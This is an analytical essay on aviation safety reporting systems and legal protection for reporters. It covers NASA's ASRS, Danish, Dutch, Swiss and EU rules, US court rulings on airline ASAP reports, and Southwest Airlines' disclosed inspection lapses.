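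If the controller had also missed the deviation, the FAA would probably never have heard of it. NASA would then have the only account of how a call from the cabin led to a wrong altitude, which is the kind of information the system exists to collect. The pilot has a selfish reason to report it, because she cannot be sure that nobody noticed. The number of reports therefore partly reflects how many pilots want protection from penalties, and a pilot can get the waiver as easily with a thin account as with a candid one.

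### Volumes and confidentiality

ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by its fiftieth anniversary, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) shows that it received 11,992 in June 2026, almost half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

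These totals are weaker evidence of trust in NASA than they seem. In a 2025 filing, the *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from their own programmes. People would send the other 18,900 or so to NASA themselves. The number sent directly may even have fallen since the 1990s, when airline-run programmes were still new.

The record on confidentiality is better evidence. *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (AIN, 2006) reports that, according to ASRS officials, nobody had breached a reporter's identity in 30 years and no reporter had been prosecuted solely because of a report. The FAA repeated in 2021 that there had been no breach under NASA's management. Both statements come from the agencies responsible, but pilots' unions would have had good reason to publicize a leak. NASA can promise confidentiality with some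 assurance because it destroys reporters' names. It also says that two exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act protect identifying details from public requests.

### What the reports cannot show

NASA warns users of its data that voluntary reports cannot show how often any type of event occurs. It receives several thousand reports of missed altitudes each year. According to NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), these might be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. One region may appear to have more near-collisions than another only because its pilots know the reporting system better. An increase in reports could therefore mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more people know about the system.

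At best, the reports give a minimum number of events. If 881 people describe separate deviations from course, at least 881 deviations probably happened. NASA does not verify the reports, so even this minimum depends on the reporters being right.

The reports are valuable for the explanations they contain. In the late 1970s a pilot flying to Las Vegas on a moonless night reported that a controller had directed him over high ground and cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before the controller told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. Two reports were enough to expose the danger, although they could not show how often controllers had made the mistake. NASA had to rely on the FAA to act because it has no authority to correct a hazard itself.

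Removing identifying details makes reports difficult to check later. Once NASA has deleted the airline and the exact time, an investigator will struggle to match a report to radar data or a flight recording. If a new report makes an old one look important, an analyst can't call the pilot who filed the old one.

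## How European law protects reporters, and what prosecutions did to reporting

NASA went on receiving more reports after the FAA narrowed its waiver of penalties, so the American record is not enough to determine how much legal protection matters. There is more evidence from Europe, where Denmark gave reporters strong protection in 2001, while Dutch and Swiss prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over near-collisions in which nobody was hurt. The European Union (EU) has since set common rules in Regulation 376/2014, which protects reporters from their employers and from aviation authorities but leaves criminal law largely to each country.

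### Denmark protects reports and makes them compulsory

Until 2001, Danish authorities could release a pilot's safety report to the press on request, and prosecutors could use it if the pilot had broken aviation law. Denmark's aviation authority wanted to remove both risks, which required an act of parliament.

The act took effect in August 2001 and made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports or for prosecutors to base a case on what someone had reported. Anyone who breaks the guarantee of confidentiality commits an offence, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article that draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company. The act also made it compulsory for pilots and controllers to report events.

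Denmark presented its first results to an ICAO conference in September 2003 in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2003), which covers August 2001 to July 2003. Reports on flight operations rose by more than 75% compared with the pilots' reports they replaced. The authority also began to receive many air traffic reports about a type of event it had not heard about before. In 2002 it received 3,617 reports, including about 2,500 (69%) on flight operations and about 870 (24%) on air traffic control.

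The Danish authority credited the new system with a significant improvement. Reporting clearly changed, but the figures cannot show which part of the act caused the change. Conscientious people would probably have filed more reports even if Denmark had made reporting compulsory without offering any protection. The forms and categories also changed, and any new system gets attention when it starts. Controllers may already have been reporting some of these events to their employer, the air traffic service, without the reports reaching the authority. The figures Denmark gave ICAO include no earlier count of controllers' reports, so they cannot show how much those reports increased.

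Growth in flying is an unlikely explanation, because European air traffic dipped after the attacks of September 2001. The Danish authority believed it needed both the duty to report and the protection for reporters, and it may have been right. But Denmark adopted them on the same day, so it is impossible to separate their effects.

The reports were useful. Many described situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have ended up on a runway without permission, and the authority and service providers acted on them.

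Denmark's definition of a reportable occurrence excluded accidents and aircraft incidents, so the Danish numbers cover minor events. The prosecutions in the Netherlands and Switzerland concerned near-collisions between aircraft, which people may need more reassurance to report.

### The Schiphol prosecutions

On 10 December 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 began its take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in low visibility. The pilots saw a Boeing 747 under tow crossing the runway in front of them, and stopped. According to *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, the radio exchange with the driver of the tow truck had been unclear, and an assistant controller had given a trainee controller her own interpretation of where the tow was. Flight Safety Foundation's *Rejected Takeoff Prevents Runway Collision After System of ATC Defenses Fails* (2001) reports that Dutch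 investigators found the take-off clearance involved a misreading of the 747's position and direction on the ground radar.

Prosecutors charged the staff, who were convicted but not punished. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), two employees of LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organization, were convicted. A practice note on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, puts the number at three controllers and dates the convictions to 2002. LVNL reacted angrily and thought prosecutors should have charged the organization instead.

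Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, used the case to argue for laws against such prosecutions. It warned of a "don't get caught" culture in which people report little. According to Eurocontrol, as cited by Moxon in FlightGlobal, reporting fell by 50% after the Schiphol prosecution. SKYbrary's note also describes a sharp fall in reports at LVNL, but places it after the convictions of 2002.

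These claims need some caution. One account links the fall to the prosecution and the other to the convictions, and a percentage does not show how many reports LVNL normally received or whether the missing ones mattered. Eurocontrol was campaigning for legal protection when it cited the figure. Angry staff may also have withheld some reports in protest, and a protest might fade faster than fear. If LVNL made the airport safer after the near-collision, controllers may have had less to report, although this alone is unlikely to have halved the number.

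Still, the Dutch fall is harder to explain away than the Danish rise, because a new duty to report or a publicity campaign would have raised the count. The courts imposed no punishment, so if controllers stopped reporting because of this case, the trial and the criminal conviction must have frightened them. A promise of lenient sentences would then have done little to reassure them.

The Dutch authorities spent years looking for a solution. An annex to the parliamentary papers, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, proposed copying Denmark's combination of compulsory reporting and wide immunity. It also recommended that a separate body modelled on NASA's, rather than the transport inspectorate, collect and analyse the reports. According to SKYbrary's note, an agreement with the judicial authorities has been in use since January 2007, and the change to the penal code it required was very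 hard to achieve. In 2024 LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, told the prosecutors' symposium that staff dared to be open about their errors. The Dutch evidence would be considerably stronger if counts showed that reports recovered after 2007, because the same workforce would then have responded to both a rise and a fall in the risk of prosecution.

### Two Swiss near-misses in court

Article 237 of the Swiss criminal code makes it a crime to endanger public traffic, including aircraft, through negligence. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was hurt or that the negligence was gross. They used the article against two controllers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, one of whom was convicted and the other acquitted.

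| Stage | Zurich airport, 15 March 2011 | Napf region, 12 April 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First decision | Bülach District Court acquitted the controller in April 2016 | The federal prosecutor imposed a fine of 20,000 francs, which the controller contested |
| Next court | Zurich's cantonal high court convicted him in December 2018 | The Federal Criminal Court convicted him in May 2018 and imposed a suspended penalty of 18,000 francs |
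| Federal Supreme Court | Overturned the conviction in October 2019 | Upheld the conviction in June 2019 |

At Zurich, two airliners began taking off on crossing runways at the same time. The crew of one saw the other and stopped. Fabian Hummel, the controller, describes the incident with Baumgartner in *Just Culture in Switzerland* (2023). Journalists were asking the chief executive for interviews before anyone had filed the operational incident report. Hummel reported the incident voluntarily, according to a Skyguide statement in ATC Network's *Appeal by air traffic controller approved by Federal Tribunal*.

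Accident investigators published their findings in 2012, and the prosecutor used their report to bring charges in 2014. The district court acquitted Hummel and recommended that the airport and Skyguide make systemic improvements. The prosecutor filed a 40-page appeal. The case had lasted more than eight years by the time the Federal Supreme Court ruled. Hummel lost his place in the control tower within weeks of the incident, later did office work, and was fully qualified again only at the end of 2021. He remembers feeling stressed whenever an official-looking envelope arrived.

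Over Napf, a Ryanair pilot expecting turbulence asked to climb but did not give his call sign. The controller did not ask who was calling and cleared a different Ryanair aircraft, which ignored the instruction. The pilot who had asked then climbed without a clearance, towards an Airbus of the Portuguese airline TAP. Conflict warnings sounded and both crews took evasive action. The law firm VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019) gives the closest distance as 1.5 kilometres horizontally and 198 metres vertically, against prescribed minimums of about 9.3 kilometres and 305 metres. The federal prosecutor penalized the Ryanair pilot as well.

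The controller's lawyers argued that the two flight paths would never have crossed and that modern aircraft carry warning systems to catch such mistakes. The Federal Supreme Court rejected both arguments, reasoning that controllers have to anticipate other people's errors and that the loss of so much of the safety distance was strong evidence of real danger. Skyguide called this the first final conviction of a controller in Switzerland, according to ATC Network's *Federal Court rejects appeal by air traffic controller*. Skyguide reported in 2021 that a third case, over an incident at Zurich in August 2012, had ended in acquittal.

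Hummel's final acquittal depended mainly on how the judges assessed the danger, and the same question decided the Napf case. Neither judgment depended on whether the controller had been open about the mistake, so both could have given little reassurance to a Swiss controller deciding whether to report.

Protecting Hummel's own report would probably not have saved him either, since the prosecutor relied on the investigators' published findings. VISCHER similarly complains that the trial court in the Napf case judged the risk of collision solely from the investigators' analysis, without asking an independent expert, although the investigators' job is to prevent accidents, not to decide guilt. A person who cooperates fully with a safety investigation may therefore end up supplying the prosecution's evidence.

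The outcome also depended heavily on who was judging. At a training event in May 2024, two officials of the Swiss aviation regulator described a controller who had cleared an aircraft for take-off without using its call sign while another was also waiting to depart. The pilots could not be sure which of them he meant. Keusch and Dubach (2024), in *Safety Culture Just Culture*, rate the possible consequences as hazardous, but the regulator opened no criminal case because it did not consider the error grossly negligent. The Napf incident also began with a missing call sign, but in that case prosecutors applied a criminal code that punishes ordinary negligence.

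Keusch and Dubach, officials at the regulator, told their audience that inadequate protection weakens trust and leads to too few reports with too little detail. They were confident but gave no numbers. A count of reports would miss the loss of detail, because a controller who fears prosecution can satisfy the legal duty to report with two bland sentences.

### How far the numbers go

Reports rose in Denmark when it promised confidentiality and fell in the Netherlands when it prosecuted, as we would expect if protection matters. Growing safety awareness across Europe might explain the rise but not the fall. The end of the FAA's early near-miss programme, when reports collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity, fits the same pattern.

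This is reasonable evidence that protection affects reporting, but poor evidence of how much. None of these countries had a comparison group, such as controllers doing the same work under unchanged rules. The numbers also came from people who wanted stronger protection or had just introduced it, and countries where a prosecution made no difference would be unlikely to attract attention.

The share of recorded incidents that controllers report is a better measure of their willingness to report than the total number of reports, which also depends on how many things go wrong. Radar can record when two aircraft come too close whether or not anybody files a report, so an air traffic service could calculate what share of those events its controllers reported before and after a change in the law. This measure would still miss errors that leave no electronic trace.

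### What Regulation 376/2014 requires

The EU's regulation has applied since November 2015 and is directly binding in every member state. It replaced a 2003 directive that each state had to put into its own law, a step the Dutch aviation community had strongly resisted. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has adopted the regulation under an air transport agreement.

Pilots, controllers, maintenance staff and others in listed jobs must report certain kinds of event that may pose a significant risk to safety. They must report within 72 hours of learning of the event, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. Their employer then normally has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Every employer and national authority must also run a voluntary system for reporting other hazards. Employers must analyse the reports they receive, and if they find a risk, they must send the authority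 preliminary results within 30 days.

Article 15 requires governments and companies to keep the details of reports confidential and forbids using them to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld that confidentiality against Dutch journalists who wanted records about Flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine. The national aviation authority and the judicial authorities must also agree in advance how to balance justice against the continued supply of safety information.

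Article 16 protects both the people who write reports and the people mentioned in them. Names and addresses may not go into the national database, and within a company only the designated safety staff may see them unless an investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary. An employer may not penalize anyone in either group on the basis of a report. A government may not use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, and it may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only because someone reported it.

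Suppose a mechanic reports that he and a colleague left an engine panel unfastened. Their employer can retrain them both, because the regulation permits action that safety requires. It can't dismiss either of them because of the report, even though only the mechanic made it. Protecting the colleague removes a reason not to report, since few people want to get a workmate sacked. But the protection would not apply to the colleague if he had signed for an inspection he knew he hadn't carried out, because that would be wilful misconduct.

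Every employer covered by the regulation must consult staff representatives and then write internal rules explaining how it applies just culture. Each country must designate a body that employees can complain to if their employer breaks these rules. Appendix 3 does not require such a body.

#### Comparison with Appendix 3

| Question | Appendix 3 | Regulation 376/2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are mandatory reports protected? | Only recommended | Yes |
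| Are people named in a report protected? | States may choose | Yes |
| Are companies that report protected? | Yes, as sources | Article 15 limits the use of their information, but "reporter" in Article 16 means a natural person |
| What wrongdoing lifts protection? | Facts that reasonably indicate gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity may have caused the event | Wilful misconduct, or manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional responsibility |
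| What about criminal courts? | A competent authority applies the exceptions case by case | The ban on starting proceedings is subject to national criminal law |

The EU's wrongdoing exception is much narrower than Annex 19's. It requires actual wrongdoing, not merely signs of it, and a careless act must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. It also has no separate ground for criminal activity, which should help people in countries like Switzerland, where an honest mistake can be a crime.

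In practice, the regulation may help reporters very little, because its ban on starting proceedings makes an exception for national criminal law. Member states may extend the limits on using reports to civil and criminal cases, but they do not have to. Keusch and Dubach complain about these far-reaching exceptions. The regulation therefore protects reporters better from employers and licensing authorities than from prosecutors, who were the ones Dutch and Swiss controllers had reason to fear.

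The protection also applies only if the authorities know of the breach solely through a report, which narrows it further. This condition would probably have excluded Hummel, whose near-miss was in the news almost at once. Napf is less clear, since the authorities might have learned of it from Skyguide's own report. In general, the more dramatic an event is, the more likely the authorities are to learn of it from a passenger, another crew or a recording, and the less useful this protection is.

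Report totals have continued to rise in at least one member state, Austria, where the federal safety investigation authority received a record 11,505 civil aviation reports in 2025, according to OTS's *Ausschussberatungen über Verkehrstelematik und Verkehrssicherheit* (2026). The authority judged that safety was generally high, so it evidently did not read the record as a sign of growing danger. The regulation had been in force for ten years by then, so it is difficult to credit the latest increase to its protections, but the figure does suggest that people in Austria have not stopped reporting.

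### Switzerland tries to close the gap

After the Napf judgment, international groups representing controllers, pilots and air traffic companies wrote to the Swiss government asking it to change the law. Hummel was acquitted four months later, but *Swiss Controller Acquitted*, a statement by the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), said that the law still urgently needed revision.

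A serious objection was that Swiss prosecutors are generally obliged to pursue crimes they know about, and that the law is supposed to treat people equally. A surgeon or train driver whose mistake endangers someone could reasonably ask why pilots should get special treatment. In a 2022 report on how different sectors handle errors, the Swiss federal government examined several ways to address this, including a statutory exemption from the duty to prosecute and changes to Article 237. It preferred rules for individual sectors to a general rule, which meant aviation could get its own rules before other sectors did.

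Under a revised Swiss ordinance on safety investigations, in force since January 2025, investigators no longer automatically send their preliminary reports to prosecutors and no longer have to tell witnesses that they may refuse to testify. FFAC's *Gesetzesaenderungen 2024 betr. Revision VSZV* (2025), a note on a Swiss aviation law platform, explains that the government considers a right to silence contrary to just culture. The note calls it doubtful that an ordinance is enough to force people to speak. The change makes sense only if witnesses' statements cannot be used in court, since otherwise people would be made to incriminate themselves in the name of just culture.

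A larger revision of the Swiss aviation act is meant to secure that protection. Under the federal government's 2024 consultation draft, *Bundesgesetz über die Luftfahrt*, prosecutors could use what a person told safety investigators only with that person's consent. The ordinance already had this rule, but *Änderung des Luftfahrtgesetzes* (2024), a commentary by the regulator BAZL, explains that a limit on criminal procedure needs a basis in an act of parliament.

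The draft would also bar criminal courts from using a report against the person who filed it, even in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. On this point it goes beyond both the EU's rules and Appendix 3. But prosecutors could still bring a case with other evidence. They would have to drop it only if all of these conditions were met:

- the breach was an offence under the aviation act;
- the authorities knew of it solely from a report;
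- the report concerned a safety-relevant event and arrived on time;
- the case was not a serious one under the EU's definition.

Hummel would have failed the first condition, because Article 237 is part of the criminal code, and very likely the second. Another change matters more for cases like his. Keusch and Dubach said that the revision would also restrict punishment under Article 237 for negligent people who were only slightly at fault and helped the accident investigation. They stressed that other offences in the criminal code, such as negligently injuring someone, would remain fully punishable. A controller would therefore have more protection if luck prevented a collision than if the same mistake injured a passenger.

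The draft would also stop people from using the freedom of information law to obtain personal or company data from incident reports, or from the regulator's own audits and inspections. The transport ministry argued that officials would write less precisely if they had to publish everything, and that companies might hold information back. Digitale Gesellschaft (2024), a Swiss digital rights group, replied that the regulator can inspect companies without warning and that companies already have a duty to report incidents. This is a good answer for audits, because the regulator writes them itself and does not depend on anyone to volunteer them, but it is less convincing for a controller's report of a personal mistake.

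The government later sent parliament a bill that would put just culture into law, according to Bluewin's *Airports and airlines should be able to use facial recognition*. The bill would also make the federal prosecutor responsible for criminal investigations of aviation accidents and serious incidents. This change may bring more expertise and consistency, but not necessarily more leniency, since the federal prosecutor brought the Napf case.

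The lower house, the National Council, passed the revision by 130 votes to 60 in June 2026, as AeCS's *LFG Amendment Passed by a Clear Majority in the National Council* (2026) reports. The upper house passed it on 16 September by 37 votes to 4, with changes that sent the bill back to the National Council. The disagreements described in tvsvizzera.it's *Via libera degli Stati ai voli interni per le compagnie straniere* (2026) were about other parts of the bill, including whether foreign airlines may fly between Lugano and Geneva.

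## American airline reports in lawsuits, and the abuse at Southwest Airlines

The Dutch and Swiss controllers faced prosecutors, while American courts have had to decide whether people who sue an airline after a crash can see what its employees had reported beforehand. NASA's anonymized reports would not help these plaintiffs much, but many American airlines also run their own reporting programmes and keep the reports.

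### The Aviation Safety Action Program

American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA set up the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994. Other airlines followed, usually with a separate programme for each group of employees, such as pilots, mechanics or dispatchers. By March 2025 there were 767 programmes at 262 companies.

An employee sends a report to the airline, and a committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA decides how to respond. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the committee follows the evidence even if the employee or the company broke federal rules, and takes corrective action instead of punishing anyone.

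*In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (Marcus, 1997), a court opinion, describes how this worked at American Airlines. Each week the committee reviewed reports without the pilots' names. It could send an advisory to all pilots, change a procedure or recommend training for the pilot concerned. A pilot who admitted a minor, inadvertent violation might receive a letter of correction, with no finding on whether a violation had occurred. The FAA expunged the letter after two years. If the pilot's own report was the only evidence, the FAA would try to avoid issuing even a letter. The FAA also promised not to use a report to investigate other pilots who had not reported.

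The committee does not accept a report if the event involved:

- an intentional breach of the rules or intentional disregard for safety;
- criminal activity;
- alcohol or drug abuse;
- deliberate falsification.

In 2018 Congress made acceptance easier by creating a presumption that a report qualifies, in a provision reprinted in FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*. FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), a circular on the programme, lets the committee decide how much lateness should matter, whereas a pilot who misses NASA's ten-day deadline normally loses the waiver of penalties.

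ASAP involves the regulator in reviewing reports, which NASA's system was designed to avoid. This lets the airline learn about a problem while it can still question the reporter and fix the problem. But it also leaves the airline with a file of its employees' admissions, which a plaintiff's lawyer can request.

### A limited privilege in the Cali litigation

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. More than 130 lawsuits came before Stanley Marcus, a federal judge in Florida. The plaintiffs asked American for documents, and the airline withheld 23 that it said pilots had prepared for ASAP.

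American first relied on the "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some U.S. courts recognize for a company's frank review of its own conduct. Marcus had already refused to apply it to the airline's general investigation of the crash, reasoning that American would have investigated anyway to defend itself in court, answer the accident investigators and reassure the press. He refused to apply it to the ASAP documents because the privilege is meant for in-house reviews, and these reports went to the FAA and the union.

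But federal judges can recognize new privileges, and the Supreme Court had just done so for psychotherapists and their patients in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Marcus weighed the same factors for ASAP: the interests of the people sharing the information, the public's interest, what evidence a privilege would keep out of court, and whether legislatures or other courts had accepted a similar privilege.

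He argued mainly that if pilots expected plaintiffs to read their reports, many would never write them, and plaintiffs would gain nothing from a right to see reports that didn't exist. He based this on sworn statements from American's head of flight safety, the president of the Flight Safety Foundation and a manager at a pilots' union. All three came from organizations that wanted the privilege, and his opinion cites no reporting figures.

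The plaintiffs replied that pilots would keep reporting because ASAP protected them from penalties. Marcus answered that pilots also reported hazards when nobody had broken a rule, and that protection from penalties gave them no incentive to file those reports. The reports filed after the Cali crash were of this kind. The plaintiffs also offered to keep the documents under seal and remove the pilots' names, but Marcus thought pilots would still write less candidly if they knew their airline's opponents could use the reports.

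Their best objection was that an airline could collect every warning through ASAP and so prevent anyone from proving that it had known about a danger. Marcus called this legitimate but presumed that serious errors would leave records elsewhere. That is plausible for a near-collision recorded on radar, but less so for a confusing approach that a dozen pilots have complained about and flown safely. Their complaints may be the only proof that managers knew about it.

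Marcus partly met this objection by making the privilege qualified. The plaintiffs could overcome it by showing that the information was important and relevant and that they could not get it elsewhere. He would then weigh their need against the damage to confidentiality. He acknowledged that earlier ASAP reports might show that American knew of hazards in navigating to Cali. Such reports could be vital to a claim of wilful misconduct, which, if proved, would have lifted the limit that an international treaty then placed on damages.

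Marcus admitted that it is hard to explain why one needs a document one has never seen. He suggested that the plaintiffs set out their theory of the case, the evidence they already had and what they had reason to expect in the reports. If they made a persuasive case, he would read the reports privately before deciding. The plaintiffs had not yet made such a case, and American kept the reports confidential for the time being. ICAO's exception for the administration of justice, adopted 19 years later, has much the same two steps of necessity and balancing.

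### No privilege in the Lexington litigation

On 27 August 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The families' lawyers asked for the airline's ASAP reports to help show that lax safety practices had contributed to the crash. A magistrate judge issued a decision about the reports in January 2008, and Comair objected. The district judge, Karl Forester, upheld the decision on 19 February in *Opinion and Order*.

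*Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out Forester's reasoning. Comair admitted that Congress had never created a privilege for ASAP reports, but asked the court to infer one from section 40123 of title 49 of the US Code, which limits what the FAA may disclose. It warned that without the privilege "[t]he ASAP will wither and die." Forester replied that the airline should take this argument to Congress or the FAA.

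He read section 40123 as a limit on release to the general public. The FAA's regulations under it expressly allowed disclosure when a court ordered it, and he did not think that giving reports to plaintiffs under a confidentiality order made them public. He did not follow the Cali decision because it came before those regulations.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because a regulation that lets the FAA obey a court order doesn't determine when a court should issue one. The regulations also didn't settle Marcus's question of whether disclosure would stop people from reporting. Forester's argument about Congress was stronger, since Congress had dealt with the confidentiality of voluntary reports in 1996 and had restricted only the FAA. Marcus had cited the same 1996 provision, then a few months old, as a sign that Congress supported confidentiality.

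| Question | Cali, 1997 | Lexington, 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the self-critical analysis privilege apply? | No, because the reports went outside the airline | No |
| Should the court recognize a privilege for ASAP? | Yes, but plaintiffs can overcome it by showing enough need | No |
| What does the 1996 statute imply? | Congress values confidential safety reporting | Congress was concerned about release to the general public |
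| Would a confidentiality order protect reporting well enough? | No, because pilots would still be less candid | Comair did not persuade the court that more was needed |
| What happened to the reports? | American kept them from the plaintiffs for the time being | Comair handed them over |

### After the Lexington ruling

District court rulings do not bind courts in other districts, so an airline can still cite Cali. Comair also cited a 2000 ruling from Illinois. But judges in Colorado in 2005 and New York in 2007 had already decided that the FAA's regulations did not give airlines a privilege. In 2012, Kenneth Quinn, the Flight Safety Foundation's lawyer, told AeroSafety World that plaintiffs could still subpoena ASAP data in a wrongful death case, and that grand juries and local police could also obtain the data.

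In the New York case, over an American Airlines crash at Belle Harbor in 2001, the court refused the self-critical analysis privilege because ASAP reviews are not in-house and the FAA might have to release the information, according to Holland & Knight. An airline therefore has a better claim to the privilege if it keeps its analysis to itself than if it shares it with the regulator, even though sharing makes ASAP useful beyond a single company.

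Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008) reports that John Prater, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said the Lexington ruling could destroy the programme nationwide. He knew of no earlier liability case that had used an ASAP report. Forester had compared Comair's warnings to cymbals banging together very loudly. According to AIN (2008), Comair handed over its reports in March, and the Regional Airline Association said the ruling threatened the integrity of one of the FAA's most important safety programmes.

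ASAP had 172 agreements in 2009 and 767 programmes in March 2025. This growth counts against the strongest predictions of decline, but it can't show whether employees now write less candidly, which was Marcus's concern. Airlines also have another reason to keep their programmes, because federal rules now require them to have a confidential reporting system, and the FAA accepts ASAP as meeting that requirement for the employees ASAP covers.

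Employees may also care less about discovery than their employers do, since damages claims mainly threaten the airline and ASAP still protects pilots from FAA penalties. If so, the ruling left pilots' main reason to report intact, and its harm would come from changing what airlines choose to investigate and write down, which the number of programmes doesn't measure.

Plaintiffs' lawyers object to the secrecy itself. In *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation*, Rapoport and Teich (2023) argue that informing the public of the nature and legal consequences of wrongful conduct is one of the basic purposes of the justice system. On this view, even the Lexington result falls short, because a confidentiality order lets the families use the reports but keeps the public from reading them.

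### What the federal statutes protect

Congress passed section 40123 in 1996. As the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* sets out, the FAA may not disclose safety or security information that someone provided voluntarily if the head of the agency finds that:

- disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information, and the information helps the FAA do its safety and security work;
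- withholding it is consistent with those responsibilities.

Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations puts this into practice. One programme the FAA had in mind collects data from aircraft flight recorders. Airlines analyse these data for trends and let the agency inspect the results (FAA, 2022). Part 193 allows disclosure to correct an unsafe condition, carry out a criminal investigation or comply with a court order.

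Section 44735 of the same title restricts what the FAA may release under the Freedom of Information Act. None of these provisions protects the airline's own copy of a report from discovery. The airline can still claim the ordinary privileges for communications with lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit, but a routine report about a missed altitude will rarely qualify for either.

The Flight Safety Foundation publicly endorsed a "qualified exception" from discovery for voluntary reports, similar to the one for cockpit voice recordings. Under the law on those recordings, a judge listens privately and allows discovery only if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. A 2011 House amendment would have protected voluntary safety data from subpoenas. In 2012, after Congress had passed the FAA's new governing act, Quinn still considered the protection against court-ordered disclosure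 weak.

#### The 2024 safety management rule

Disclosure of safety information became an issue again when the FAA extended its safety management rules to more companies in April 2024. Companies objected to the new duty to notify other organizations of hazards because nothing would stop those organizations from publishing the information or passing it to another regulator.

The FAA conceded that section 44735 covers only its own releases under the Freedom of Information Act and does not bind private parties or other government bodies. It suggested non-disclosure agreements and advised companies to describe the hazard without revealing anything confidential.

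The agency gave the example of an air ambulance operator whose helicopter nearly hits the ground because its terrain warning is barely audible. The operator traces the fault to a warning unit that a previous owner installed. It must tell the manufacturer about the fault, but can leave out the crew's names, the near-accident and the precautions it has taken.

A non-disclosure agreement addresses the concern about trade secrets better than the concern about lawsuits. It binds the companies that sign it, but they generally can't use it to refuse a court's demand for evidence. The new rule also requires companies to keep records of these notices for at least 24 months. If a similar helicopter crashes a year later, a plaintiff will know the records should exist and can ask either company for them.

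The FAA also said that section 44735 no longer applies once a report is mandatory. Congress seems to have overruled the FAA within three weeks. Global Aerospace's *FAA Expands Safety Management System (SMS) Regulations in 2024*, an insurer's guide, says that a May 2024 law extended the section to information submitted for a safety management system, "including a system required by regulation". This is a significant gain for companies worried about journalists and competitors, but the section still restricts only the FAA.

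The same law extended section 40123 to third parties that receive protected information from the FAA. It also gave the agency 180 days to review and update Part 193 to cover ASAP, the flight-recorder programme, two programmes for air traffic staff and several other sources. In a notice on the Department of Transportation's website, the FAA had also proposed to protect safety management data that companies provide voluntarily, partly so it could share them with other agencies. These measures all govern information after it reaches the FAA, and the report in the airline's files remains open to discovery.

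### Southwest's missed inspections

Southwest Airlines, the pilots' union and the FAA filed briefs supporting confidentiality in the Lexington case, according to Claims Journal. On 6 March 2008, sixteen days after the ruling, the FAA announced that it was seeking a $10.2 million penalty from Southwest over violations that the airline had itself disclosed.

Southwest had used the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, a scheme for companies that is separate from ASAP. According to the FAA's ASAP circular, the agency's general policy is to forgo enforcement if a company detects a violation, discloses it and promptly acts to prevent a repeat.

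The FAA required airlines to inspect the fuselages of older Boeing 737s regularly for fatigue cracks. It alleged that between June 2006 and March 2007 Southwest flew 46 of these aircraft on 59,791 flights with inspections overdue. In March 2007 the airline discovered the lapse and told the FAA. An aircraft overdue for a mandatory inspection may not carry passengers, but Southwest flew the same aircraft on another 1,451 flights over the next nine days. When it inspected them, it found cracks in six.

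The FAA supervisor who oversaw Southwest's maintenance accepted the disclosure and let the aircraft keep flying. The airline's compliance manager had worked at the same FAA office. Two inspectors there objected and eventually took their complaints to Congress.

Calvin Scovel, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, told a House committee in April 2008 that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had developed an overly collaborative relationship with the airline. The office had repeatedly let Southwest disclose violations such as missed inspections without making sure the airline fixed the underlying problem. Scovel thought the FAA relied too heavily on self-disclosure. In 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million and make safety improvements.

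### Did protection shelter a violator?

For about a year, Southwest benefited from reporting its violation, even though it was still breaking the rule when it reported it. The penalty came only after two inspectors had risked their careers. Confidentiality made this easier, because passengers and journalists could not know that the airline had admitted to flying uninspected aircraft and was still flying them.

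Defenders of voluntary disclosure replied that the FAA had misapplied the programme. Southwest had not taken prompt corrective action, so it did not qualify for leniency, and the FAA could still seek a penalty. They could also point out that the airline had found the lapse itself. Without the programme, it might have inspected the aircraft and told nobody. Later in 2008, an independent panel appointed by the transportation secretary supported keeping the voluntary programmes.

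They were right about the terms of the programme, but the effect of those terms depended on the official who applied them. The same office received the disclosure, judged whether the airline had met the conditions and was accountable for the airline's safety record, so it had reason to settle matters quietly. An ASAP committee is somewhat harder to capture because three organizations have to deal with each report, although none of them represents passengers.

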